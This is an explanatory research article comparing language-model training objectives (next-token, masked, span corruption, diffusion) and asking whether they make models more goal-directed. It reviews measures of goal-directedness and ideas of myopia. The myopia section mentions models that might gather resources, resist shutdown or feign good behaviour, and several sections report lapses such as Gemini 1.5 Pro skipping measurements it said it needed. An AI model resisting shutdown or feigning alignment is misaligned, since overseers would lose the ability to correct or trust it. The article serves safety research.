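# Do different self-supervised training objectives make models more or less goal-directed?

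## The training objectives and how each model generates

Large language models first learn by predicting parts of a text from other parts. Developers choose whether a model predicts the next word, fills in blanks, or restores a text from a badly damaged copy. Does that choice affect how goal-directed the model is, meaning how much it tends to use its abilities to bring about a particular outcome?

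The question has three parts, which can have different answers: whether a model shows goal-directed behaviour straight after self-supervised training, how easily a user can steer it towards a goal, and how readily further training turns it into an agent, a system that acts over many steps. Answering any of them starts with what a model learns under each objective.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At a given position, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In self-supervised training, a program withholds a token from the text, the model predicts it, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, to make the withheld token more probable. Because the withheld token is the right answer, nobody has to label the text, so this stage can use trillions of tokens. The result is a base model. Fine-tuning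 then continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers.

### What each loss measures

Training reduces a number called the loss. For every objective here, the loss is built from the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. This logarithmic term is zero when the probability is 1, and it grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. The objectives differ in which tokens the model predicts and what it predicts them from.

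The autoregressive objective, the one behind GPT-style models, covers every token in turn, each predicted from the tokens before it. For a text x₁, x₂, …, xₙ:

Autoregressive loss = −Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

By the chain rule of probability, the product of these predictions is the probability of the whole text, so the loss is exactly minus the log probability of that text. During training, the model always predicts from the true text rather than from its own output, which is called teacher forcing. Teacher forcing lets a transformer, the standard network for language, train on all positions in parallel. Dieleman (2026) credits the success of large language models to this highly scalable method in *Continuous diffusion language models*.

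The masked objective uses context on both sides. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, chose 15% of the tokens in each text at random and trained the model to predict only those:

Masked loss = −Σ log p(xᵢ | altered text), summed over the chosen 15% of positions

Devlin and colleagues replaced each chosen token with a special mask token 80% of the time or a random token 10% of the time, and left it unchanged the other 10%. They added the last two cases because the mask token never appears in the fine-tuning text.

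Denoising objectives delete whole stretches. The model T5, which *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) introduced, learned by span corruption. In that work's own illustration, the sentence "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week" loses "for inviting" and "last". One marker takes the place of each gap, however many words are missing. The model reads the damaged sentence and writes out the missing pieces in order, with the markers between them. If y₁, y₂, … is that list of pieces and markers, then:

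Span-corruption loss = −Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | damaged text, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

T5 reads in both directions but, like an autoregressive model, writes from left to right and is trained with teacher forcing. The released T5 was trained on text with 15% of the tokens hidden, in spans averaging three tokens.

Diffusion objectives go further and train on every degree of damage. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained a model called LLaDA with masked diffusion, the commonest form for text. For each training text they drew a masking rate t at random between 0 and 1, hid each token with probability t, and had the model predict all the hidden tokens at once:

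Masked diffusion loss = −E[(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | visible tokens)], summed over the hidden positions

E denotes the average over the random draws. A higher masking rate hides more tokens, which adds more terms to the sum. The factor 1/t cancels this effect, so light and heavy masking count equally. The resulting loss is an upper bound on the negative log probability of the text, whereas the autoregressive loss equals it exactly.

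The masked diffusion loss closely resembles BERT's. *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2024) shows that it is a weighted average of BERT-style losses at different masking rates. The varying rate is nearly the only difference between the two formulas, but it determines whether the model can generate text in practice.

Uniform diffusion, also called multinomial diffusion, corrupts text by replacing tokens with random ones from the vocabulary, rather than with masks, until only noise remains. *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) traces the method to work from 2021, which appeared alongside D3PM, a general framework that covers both masking and random replacement. Random replacements, unlike masks, don't show which tokens have been changed, so the model has to treat every token as possibly wrong. At each noise level, its loss compares the model's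 distribution for one small step back towards the clean text with the true distribution for that step.

One clear advantage of uniform diffusion is that the model can change tokens it has already restored, whereas masked diffusion leaves them fixed for the rest of the process. *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025) describes hybrids that add a uniform component to masking for this reason. Masking has still produced better language models so far. *Your Absorbing Discrete Diffusion Secretly Models the Conditional Distributions of Clean Data* (Ou, Nie and colleagues, 2024) reports that the masked version of one small diffusion model had a perplexity of about 52 on a test of long passages, compared with about 65 for the uniform version. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.) Another family of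 models turns tokens into vectors and adds continuous noise to them, as image generators do. Dieleman writes that this approach almost disappeared after 2023 but has recently become more common again.

Block diffusion combines the autoregressive and diffusion objectives, and the block size determines how close it is to each. In *Block Diffusion*, Arriola, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) split the text into blocks of equal length, applied the diffusion loss inside each block with all earlier blocks visible and undamaged, and summed the losses. This total equals the autoregressive loss on average when each block is one token long, and it is the ordinary diffusion loss when one block covers the whole text.

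### One sentence under every objective

Take the sentence "Anna boils two eggs" and count each word as one token that keeps its place, so that p(two | Anna, eggs) is the probability of "two" in third position given "Anna" in first and "eggs" in fourth. Fifteen per cent of four tokens is less than one, so let the masked objective hide a single word, and let span corruption delete two neighbouring words. Each objective then trains these probabilities:

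- Autoregressive (4): p(Anna), p(boils | Anna), p(two | Anna, boils), p(eggs | Anna, boils, two).
- Masked (4): p(Anna | boils, two, eggs), p(boils | Anna, two, eggs), p(two | Anna, boils, eggs), p(eggs | Anna, boils, two).
- Span corruption (6): p(Anna | two, eggs) and p(boils | Anna, two, eggs) when the first two words are missing; p(boils | Anna, eggs) and p(two | Anna, boils, eggs) for the middle two; p(two | Anna, boils) and p(eggs | Anna, boils, two) for the last two. The model also predicts the markers, and with them where each gap ends.
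- Masked diffusion (32): every word given every possible selection of the other three. For "two" these are p(two), p(two | Anna), p(two | boils), p(two | eggs), p(two | Anna, boils), p(two | Anna, eggs), p(two | boils, eggs) and p(two | Anna, boils, eggs). "Anna", "boils" and "eggs" have eight each in the same pattern.
- Block diffusion with blocks of two (8): p(Anna), p(boils), p(Anna | boils) and p(boils | Anna) in the opening block; p(two | Anna, boils), p(eggs | Anna, boils), p(two | Anna, boils, eggs) and p(eggs | Anna, boils, two) in the closing one.

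Uniform diffusion is an exception to the pattern because its contexts contain incorrect words. Given "Anna purple two eggs" and the noise level, the model estimates the original word at all four positions, including the three that are unchanged.

The masked diffusion list contains the whole autoregressive list and the whole masked list, but it weights the predictions unevenly. For four tokens, averaging over t gives a weight of 1/4 to each prediction made from no visible words or from three, and 1/12 to each prediction made from one or two. Writing the sentence in each of its 24 possible orders, adding up the four predictions each time, and averaging gives exactly the same weights. Ou and colleagues proved the general result that the masked diffusion loss equals the autoregressive loss averaged over all orders of the tokens.

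Because of this breadth, the four left-to-right predictions that make up all of the autoregressive loss carry one sixth of the total weight in the diffusion loss, and their share shrinks quickly as texts get longer. A diffusion model has many more predictions to learn from the same sentence than an autoregressive model of the same size.

### How each model writes

An autoregressive model generates text the same way it was trained, by predicting the next token. It outputs probabilities for the next token, the sampler (the procedure that turns predictions into text) draws a token from them, and that token joins the context for the next prediction. T5 can generate text in much the same way if a user puts a gap marker at the end of a prompt, because the model fills the gap from left to right.

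BERT's training provides no such procedure for generating text. BERT learns to fill a few blanks in a nearly complete text, while generation starts with no text. Filling every blank at once fails even for a perfect model, because the model predicts each blank separately. Suppose half of all texts read "Anna boils two eggs" and the other half "Anna boils one egg". If the last two words are hidden, the correct probabilities are one half each for "two" and "one", and one half each for "eggs" and "egg". Sampling each word independently therefore produces "two egg" or "one eggs" half of the time.

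Torroba Hennigen and Kim (2023), in *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models*, used real sentences to measure how much accuracy is lost when BERT fills blanks separately. They hid two adjacent tokens and combined BERT's separate predictions into a joint prediction. On one dataset, the smaller BERT model had a perplexity of about 75 per token. When they instead computed the joint distribution that best fitted BERT's own one-blank predictions, perplexity fell to about 22. BERT had learned a good deal about how neighbouring words depend on each other, but filling the blanks separately did not use that knowledge.

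Filling the blanks one after another avoids the mismatch, but BERT's predictions can contradict each other. *CONTESTS* (2024) gives a toy example with two words, each either "yes" or "no". A model assigns probability 0.9 to the second word being "yes", and 0.9 to the first being "yes" if the second is, so "yes yes" has probability 0.81. The same model assigns probability 0.1 to the first word being "yes", and 0.1 to the second being "yes" if the first is, so "yes yes" has probability 0.01. No single distribution over sentences is consistent with both pairs of predictions.

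*Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (Young, Chen and You, 2023) uses a count of model outputs to explain why a masked model's predictions can conflict. With a vocabulary of V tokens and texts of length n, it takes Vⁿ − 1 independent numbers to fix a distribution over texts. A left-to-right model outputs that many, so its predictions cannot conflict, even before training. A masked model that predicts one blank at a time outputs n × (Vⁿ − Vⁿ⁻¹) numbers, which for long texts is far more than needed, and the loss does not force them to agree. Conflicts also occur in large models. When Young and colleagues changed only the pattern of blanks, UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model trained with a mixture of denoising tasks, gave different answers to the same multiple-choice question 14% of the time.

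BERT can still be used to generate text. In *BERT has a Mouth, and It Must Speak* (2019), Wang and Cho used Gibbs sampling, repeatedly hiding one token and redrawing it from the model's prediction, and obtained fairly fluent sentences. Later work found that this procedure does not sample from the distribution they had first attributed to BERT. *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* (2022) found that it does converge to a well-defined distribution if it visits the positions in a fixed order. But that distribution depends on the procedure as well as the model, and in this sense BERT has no natural way to generate text.

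A diffusion model has a built-in procedure for generating text because its training loss covers every level of masking, from fully masked to complete text. LLaDA starts from a sequence of masks of a chosen length, which corresponds to t = 1. The model predicts all the masked words at once, and the sampler keeps some of the predictions and masks the rest again. This repeats at lower values of t until no masks remain. In a step from t to a smaller value s, the sampler masks a share s/t of the new predictions again. With four masks and a first step to t = 0.75, it keeps about one word, and the model predicts the other three again using that word as context.

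The "two egg" problem returns whenever the sampler keeps several words from the same step, because the model predicts each word separately. Keeping only one word per step avoids it. In theory the sampler should choose at random which words to keep, but Nie and colleagues found it effective to keep those predicted with the highest confidence. Such choices can change what a model writes without changing its weights. Block diffusion runs the same cycle inside one block, fixes the result and moves on to the next, which allows texts of any length. However, *Set Diffusion* (2026) points out that the model must finish each block before it starts another and cannot fill in text at arbitrary places.

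### Why perfect models would behave alike

A perfect autoregressive model and a perfect diffusion model of the same data would produce the same distribution of texts if both were sampled exactly, so they would behave alike.

For any given context, the average of −log p is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies in the data. A perfect autoregressive model therefore has the correct value for each of its four probabilities in the example, and a perfect masked diffusion model has the correct value for each of its thirty-two. When the diffusion model reveals one word at a time from left to right, drawing each from its predicted probabilities, it uses the same four probabilities as the autoregressive model. If it goes from right to left, it multiplies p(eggs), p(two | eggs), p(boils | two, eggs) and p(Anna | boils, two, eggs), and the product is the same because these are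 all true frequencies of the same data. The same is true of every other order. Uniform diffusion reaches the same distribution in the limit of many very small steps.

Nie and colleagues base their case for LLaDA on this property, which statisticians call Fisher consistency. With unlimited data, a large enough network and perfect training, the model recovers the true distribution. They therefore expect abilities such as following instructions not to be unique to autoregressive models. The argument applies equally to goals. If some fraction of the continuations of a prompt show a person scheming for a promotion or an agent working through a plan, a perfect model of either kind generates such continuations at the same rate.

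Real models can still differ for four reasons: imperfect learning, the sampler, unfamiliar inputs and later training.

Because learning is imperfect, two losses with the same expected value can still produce different models. Arriola and colleagues trained a block diffusion model with blocks of one token, which makes its expected loss equal to the autoregressive loss. The autoregressive model reached a perplexity of 22.88, while the diffusion model did worse, at 25.56. Random masking hid about half the tokens in each batch, so each training step used half as many predictions and was noisier. When the researchers masked every token instead, the diffusion model also reached 22.88, which shows that the noise caused the whole gap.

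With longer blocks or whole texts, the extra predictions add to the difficulty. Ou and colleagues note that a trained diffusion model generally gives the same text different probabilities in different orders, whereas a perfect one would give it the same probability in every order. Nie and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that masked diffusion needs 16 times as much computation as autoregressive training to reach the same likelihood. They doubt that this figure is a good guide to usefulness, since diffusion training optimises only a bound on the likelihood. When they trained both kinds of model on the same data, LLaDA performed about as well overall as the autoregressive models on six standard tasks. So the objectives do produce different models at realistic scales, but the models differ less than the likelihood figures suggest.

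The equivalence fails whenever the sampler departs from the model's probabilities, for instance by keeping several tokens per step or always taking the most likely token. It also fails on unfamiliar inputs, because the proof covers only contexts that occur in the data. For any other prompt, no loss determines the right answer, so two perfectly trained models may give different outputs. This gap is serious for agents, which often work in situations that no one has written about. Fine-tuning can also make the models diverge, because it acts on the weights, and two networks may define the same distribution with quite different weights and internal computations.

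### The large diffusion models

By late 2026, diffusion language models had gone from research projects to commercial products, but most language models were still autoregressive. A diffusion model is either native, meaning it was trained by diffusion from scratch, or converted, meaning its training started from the weights of an autoregressive model.

The best-known native model is LLaDA, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 2.3 trillion tokens of text. It was followed by LLaDA-MoE, which is also native. More models are converted. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) lists DiffusionLLaMA, Dream-7B, RND1 and SDAR, and adds two new ones, with 16 billion and 100 billion parameters. Newer models such as DiffusionGemma and LLaDA2.2 also have published scores as agents. Closed models include Gemini Diffusion, which *Uniform Diffusion Models Revisited* (2026) cites as an experimental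 Google DeepMind model of May 2025, and Mercury 2.5, which Inception released in September 2026. *Introducing Mercury 2.5* describes Inception's model as the largest diffusion language model ever trained, to the company's knowledge, but doesn't give its size or starting weights.

Developers convert autoregressive models into diffusion models because training from scratch is expensive and the existing models already contain much knowledge. Bie and colleagues started by treating an autoregressive model as a block diffusion model with blocks of one token. They raised the block size in stages to 4,096 tokens, trained at length on whole sequences, and then shrank the blocks again, to 32 tokens for example, so that the model would generate text quickly. After fine-tuning, the 100-billion-parameter model averaged 73.2 across a broad set of benchmarks, compared with 72.2 for its autoregressive counterpart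 from the same family.

We would expect such close scores if a converted model inherited most of its knowledge, which makes converted models hard to use as evidence about training objectives. Any habits of planning or pursuing goals that the original model learned from next-token prediction may survive the conversion. A difference between a converted model and its parent reflects the added diffusion training, along with any new data and fine-tuning. Researchers need to compare native diffusion models with autoregressive models trained on the same data to learn what diffusion does from the start, but few pairs like the ones Nie and colleagues built exist.

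## What goal-directedness means and how it is measured

Goal-directedness is different from capability. A grandmaster who plays chess carelessly will probably still beat a beginner who thinks hard about every move, so the result is a poor guide to how much of their ability each player put into winning. Similarly, a language model that fails a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it.

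Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues define goal-directedness as a "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal" (*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, 2025). Arike, Donoway and Hobbhahn, however, count competence as part of goal-directedness, because an incompetent system does less harm whatever its aims (*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Language Models*, 2024). Their definition makes sense for judging how dangerous a finished model is, but it is less useful for comparing training objectives, since an objective that made models better at everything would also appear to make them more goal-directed.

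More capability generally makes success more likely, whereas a tendency can be too weak or too strong. For example, suppose someone must choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest average payoff, but both a very cautious and a very reckless chooser will miss it. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) model this with a curve in which success is likely only when the tendency is within an ideal range. They predicted the behaviour of language models better from capabilities and tendencies together than from either alone. They did not test goal-directedness, but it plausibly works the same way. For example, people usually want an agent that tries to make money but doesn't commit fraud to do it.

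### When the three answers differ

A base model's behaviour, its steerability (how reliably a user can make its output meet a stated goal without retraining it) and how easily it can be turned into an agent can vary separately. Given the opening of a customer's complaint, a base model will probably continue the complaint rather than try to resolve it, but fine-tuning on helpful replies can turn the same model into a capable assistant. The base model's behaviour is also open to interpretation. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) listed as an open problem whether pretrained language models are better described as predictors or as agents.

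Diffusion models also give mixed results. The survey *Diffusion Language Models for Mobile Edge Agentic AI* (2026) reports that users can steer some of them towards a constraint without retraining, while autoregressive models struggle to fill gaps in the middle of a text. But when *The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows* (Lu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested existing models on household chores and other simulated tasks, LLaDA completed 7.5% of them and the autoregressive Qwen-8B completed 45.0%. Fine-tuning can narrow such gaps. *DLLM Agent* (Zhen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained a diffusion model and an autoregressive model on the same records of agents at work, and the two reached comparable accuracy. These studies used different diffusion models, so they don't trace one model's progress, but they show why a poor result before agent training is weak evidence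 of how a model will perform afterwards.

### Comparing performance with ability

Everitt and colleagues measure goal-directedness by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it used its abilities fully:

Goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (full-ability performance − random performance)

A score of 1 means that the model fully uses its abilities, and 0 means that it does no better than random choice. It is hard to estimate how well a model would do if it fully used its abilities, so the researchers chose tasks that divide into smaller skills, tested each skill separately, and calculated how well a model with exactly those skills should do on the whole task.

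They used Blocksworld, a simulated environment in which a model measures and stacks blocks by writing commands. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high. Measurements have a typical error of about 10%, so a careful model measures each block several times. In the information-gathering task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The score comes from four steps:

1. The researchers ask the model only to estimate the height of one block, and they record its errors over many trials.
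2. They simulate a builder that makes errors of that size on every block and stacks the two that seem tallest. The average height of its towers is the full-ability performance.
3. They simulate a builder that picks two blocks at random.
4. They compare both averages with the towers that the model actually builds.

Suppose random towers average 15 cm. A model builds towers of 16 cm, and the simulation predicts 17 cm for a model with its measuring skills. Its score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. Another model measures less accurately, so the simulation predicts only 16 cm for it. If it also builds towers of 16 cm, it scores 1, because it has done all that its measuring ability allows.

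The other three tasks involve two towers of nearly equal height. In the cognitive-effort task, the model knows the heights and only has to name a good arrangement. The relevant skills are thinking up arrangements, calculating their heights and picking the best. In the plan-and-execute task, the model must also build the towers. The environment sometimes replaces its action with a random one or interrupts with an irrelevant Wikipedia passage. In the combined task, the model isn't told the heights either, so it needs every skill.

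Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. None was fully goal-directed on the information-gathering or combined task, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking any.

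The goal-directedness scores differed from task performance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a requested arrangement, but they did no better than other models when they had to both plan and build, so they received lower scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash received very high scores on the same task, although they did not solve it perfectly. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. This consistency matters for comparing training objectives because it suggests that the score reflects something about the model, not just one task. However, all the tasks took place in one simple environment, so we don't yet know whether the ranking would hold elsewhere.

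The method covers only goals that the prompt sets, so it is better evidence of steerability than of whether a base model has goals of its own. A model with a competing goal can also appear to lack effort. Arike and colleagues found an example in a simulated business where the model had to maximise profit. GPT-4o usually did much better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it did poorly when the most profitable options were illegal or went against company values. They suggest this was because it had been trained to be harmless.

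### Comparing behaviour with what a goal predicts

A different approach starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us to predict it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. They begin with a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome, and measure how much better it predicts the system's actions than chance does:

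MEG = max over β of the average of Σ [log p_β(action) − log(1 / number of available actions)]

The sum covers every decision in the task, and the average is over what the system actually does. p_β is the probability of an action for an imagined agent that pursues the utility function with reliability β. At β = 0 this agent acts at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more consistently. For each level of success, its behavior is otherwise as random as possible, so the prediction requires no assumptions about the agent beyond its goal and its success. Taking the maximum over β lets an imperfect agent count as partly goal-directed.

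MacDermott and colleagues describe a mouse that can move left or right, with cheese on one side. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The imagined agent moves towards it with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β), which equals 0.8 when β = log 2. Using these probabilities to predict the mouse's moves gives an average log probability of 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives log ½ = −0.69, so MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. Because β can be negative, a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19.

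If the goal is unknown, the researchers search through a range of utility functions and keep the one that best predicts behaviour. In one experiment they enlarged the target area in a small grid. The score for the stated goal fell, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. The score with an unknown goal stayed high, because the best policy always headed for the nearest target squares and a narrower goal predicted that behaviour well.

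For any system that always acts the same way in the same situation, some utility function rewards exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little. Researchers would have to choose an outcome beyond the text, such as whether a program the model wrote passes its tests. MEG also does not separate goal-directedness from ability. A mouse with a poor sense of smell can score as low as one that is indifferent to cheese.

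Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, consider many possible goals at once. They compare two ways of generating a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. One way picks a policy at random. The other picks a random reward function and then finds a policy that is near-optimal for it. In the version with sparse rewards, only some situations or moves earn anything, so a good policy often has to work towards rewards many steps away. The score is a ratio:

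Goal-directedness = P(policy | near-optimal for a random sparse reward) / P(policy | chosen at random)

These probabilities are usually impossible to calculate directly, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier on equal numbers of policies from the two sources. If the classifier gives a probability q that a policy came from the first source, the policy's score is the ratio q / (1 − q), so a probability of 0.8 gives a score of 4. In small artificial environments with ten states, policies with high scores tended to keep more states within reach and to stay in place less often.

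Xu and Rivera also fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, applying the loss to one random token per text, ten tokens or all of them. They trained a classifier on the models' activations, the numbers that a network computes while processing text, to distinguish the one-token models from the all-token models. On a second mathematics dataset, the classifier still separated the two groups and placed the ten-token models between them.

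This experiment resembles the comparison we need because self-supervised objectives also differ in how many tokens they cover. But a loss on one token is only loosely similar to a sparse reward, because it still supplies the correct answer for that token, while a sparse reward leaves a system to discover the steps that lead to it. The classifier detected how the models had been trained, which does not show that the one-token models pursued goals more. In an appendix, Xu and Rivera speculate that pretraining gives such detailed feedback that it could produce capable models with little goal-directedness. If so, this would presumably be true of every self-supervised objective, because each one supplies the correct tokens.

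Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. If a mouse will fall into a black hole whichever way it moves, random movement is indistinguishable from seeking the black hole. Even when the grid contains cheese, the mouse's goal might be to get that piece or any piece, and to eat it now or save it for later. They acknowledge that Everitt and colleagues' method could in theory avoid some of these problems by taking ability into account. Their objection is strongest against claims that a system has one particular goal. It matters less when comparing two models, because researchers can give both the same stated goal and tasks, and any vagueness in the goal then affects both scores.

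### Comparing behaviour with internal beliefs

A perfect autoregressive model and a perfect diffusion model behave alike under exact sampling, so any difference between them would be internal, and measures of behaviour could not detect it. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine behavioural tests with an examination of a model's internals in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, an autoregressive reasoning model from OpenAI, as it moved through grids of 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares. The model received the whole grid as text, reasoned, and chose one move at a time towards a goal square.

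The model's moves were optimal 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model responded to the task rather than to accidental features of the layout. It also handled intermediate goals. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every trial.

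However, with the door removed and the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of trials, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. Such a habit can look like a goal even though it doesn't help with the task.

The researchers then trained probes, small networks that read information from another network's activations, to reconstruct the model's internal map of the grid. The probes identified about 70% of squares correctly. They usually placed the agent and the goal near their true positions but were less accurate on walls. The researchers used the decoded maps to check whether the model's wrong moves were reasonable given its apparent representation of the grid. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were not optimal on the real grid were optimal on the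 decoded map.

Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from inaccurate beliefs rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but the percentage may overstate how many. Open grids often have two equally good moves out of four, so a wrong move can fit a slightly inaccurate decoded map by chance. Across all moves, the model's choices also agreed with the real grid more often than with the decoded map, so the probe probably missed information that the model used.

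Another probe predicted the agent's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 66% of the time using activations recorded after the model had reasoned, compared with 42% using activations from before reasoning and 25% by chance. Using the activations from before reasoning, it got the first five moves all correct in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% by chance. Chance is easy to beat, however, because a path often continues in the same direction.

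The probes also don't show that the model used these maps and plans to choose its moves. To test this, the researchers replaced some activations with ones from a grid where the agent or goal was elsewhere. The model's choices changed only when they did this in every layer at once, and only at the tokens describing the grid or just before the action. Replacing activations in a single layer at the positions where the probes had read the map had no effect.

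### The missing comparison and its substitutes

No study appears to have applied any of these measures to models that differ only in their self-supervised objective, though suitable models exist. Besides the pairs that Nie and colleagues built, *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes two models trained with the same data, computing budget and hardware, and *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) compares models with the same architecture and data.

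Small base models follow instructions poorly, which is a likely obstacle. If a model's full-ability performance in Blocksworld were barely better than random, the score's denominator would be close to zero and the score would mean little. Fine-tuning both models to follow instructions would help, but the result would reflect the fine-tuning as well as the original objective.

Some experiments vary the training signal and look for changes in planning. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) fine-tuned one small language model in different ways on a task of choosing tools. Rewarding only the final outcome produced choices like those of a planner that considers all the remaining steps, while rewarding each step produced choices closer to a rule that looks one step ahead. So the training signal can change how far ahead a model plans, but these signals were rewards, not self-supervised losses. *Transformers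 Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction* (2024) is more relevant because it compares next-token prediction with a masked objective, but it tested whether models could solve mazes, not whether they made full use of their abilities.

The rest of the evidence therefore relies on three substitutes: planning tests, control tests and agent benchmarks.

Planning tests, such as mazes and logic puzzles, show whether an objective helps a model find a sequence of steps that reaches a goal. Researchers can train small models from scratch for these tests, which makes it easy to hold the data fixed. But the training examples are usually solved puzzles, so a model may succeed by imitating solutions, and its success doesn't show whether it would pursue a goal in other settings. It can also be hard to tell why one objective does better than another. *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language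 Models* (2026) notes that diffusion models do especially well on planning and constraint tasks, and that it is unclear whether their flexible generation order and better handling of subgoals fully explain the gap. Signs of latent planning inside a model, such as a rhyme chosen before the line that leads to it, are evidence that the model can plan, but not that it has a lasting aim.

Control tests measure whether a model's text meets a requirement that the user sets, such as a topic or a fixed ending. They are direct evidence of steerability, but sometimes much of the work of meeting the requirement is done outside the model. In one method for diffusion models, a separate program scores the unfinished text and pushes each step towards the requirement. The model could then do well on the test even if it had no goals of its own.

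Agent benchmarks come closest to the behaviour that matters in practice, because the model has to act, observe the results and continue over many steps. They are also the hardest to interpret. A model can fail because it lacks knowledge, writes a command in the wrong format or gives up too early, and the final score doesn't distinguish these causes. Persistence is ambiguous too. Lu and colleagues found that diffusion models often repeated the same failed action, and Everitt and colleagues warn that a model stuck in a loop of repeated measurements can look determined. Scores also depend on the sampler. Lu and colleagues raised one diffusion model's success rate on household tasks from 3.3% to 10.4% by changing only how it generated text.

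## Whether the training loss rewards influencing the future

A forecaster paid for accuracy has a reason to make the forecasts come true. A language model could in principle do this by steering the text it writes towards passages that are easy to predict. A training loss that rewarded such steering would give every model trained with it that goal, whatever the training texts. You can tell from the formula for each loss whether it does, without an experiment comparing the trained models.

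### Three kinds of myopia

*How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023), a post on a forum for AI safety research, separates three properties that researchers have called myopia, or short-sightedness. A model with cognitive myopia doesn't think about the future. A model with value myopia cares only about the accuracy of its present prediction. A consequence-blind model may think about the future, but it chooses its outputs without regard to their effects.

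Consequence-blindness matters most for goal-directedness, because pursuing a goal means choosing actions for their effects. A model that ignores the effects of its outputs has no instrumental reason to gather resources, resist shutdown or feign good behaviour.

The autoregressive objective does not produce cognitive myopia. Strong chess players choose a move by considering the replies to it, so a model that does the same will have a lower loss when predicting the next move in a game record, even though it cannot see the later moves. Whether the objective produces the other two kinds of myopia depends on how training adjusts the weights.

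### How early computation serves later predictions

A transformer computes activations at each position in the text, and a mechanism called attention lets the computation at later positions use activations from earlier ones. Training adjusts the weights using the gradient, which measures how much a small change in each weight would raise or lower the loss. Because later predictions use earlier activations, part of the gradient flows back from the later losses to the earlier computation.

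Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, make this precise by imagining that each position i has its own copy of the weights, θᵢ. If ℓⱼ is the average loss at position j, then:

Gradient for position i = ∂ℓᵢ/∂θᵢ + Σ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ, summed over all later positions j

The first term improves the prediction at position i, while the others make the computation there more useful to later predictions. The autoregressive objective therefore doesn't produce value myopia either. When the next word is easy to predict, a model can use most of its computation to prepare for harder words later. For example, a model that reads "The Eiffel Tower" begins to retrieve facts such as the tower's location, although the next word is almost certainly "is". A model with unlimited capacity could do both fully, but a real one has to divide its capacity between predicting the next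 word and preparing for later ones.

Researchers can remove the extra terms with a stop-gradient, which lets later positions read earlier activations but blocks the gradient from flowing back. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes informal experiments at Conjecture, an AI company. The researchers trained four ordinary transformers and four with stop-gradients, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on the same data, and tuned the training settings separately for each design. Blocking the gradient did very little harm at 117 million parameters, but the harm increased with size. The post gives no figures and warns against treating these preliminary results as strong evidence.

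Wu and colleagues later published measurements, first on an invented task that requires preparation. At each position the model receives a random number and the result of a coin flip. Depending on the flip, it must either repeat the number or multiply each of the previous ten numbers by ten and add up the sines of the results. A model that calculates each sine as soon as the number appears can add the stored results later. When the sum was required 30% of the time, the ordinary model had a loss of 0.003, compared with 1.03 for the stop-gradient model. Always answering zero gives a loss of 1.26, so the stop-gradient model had learned very little.

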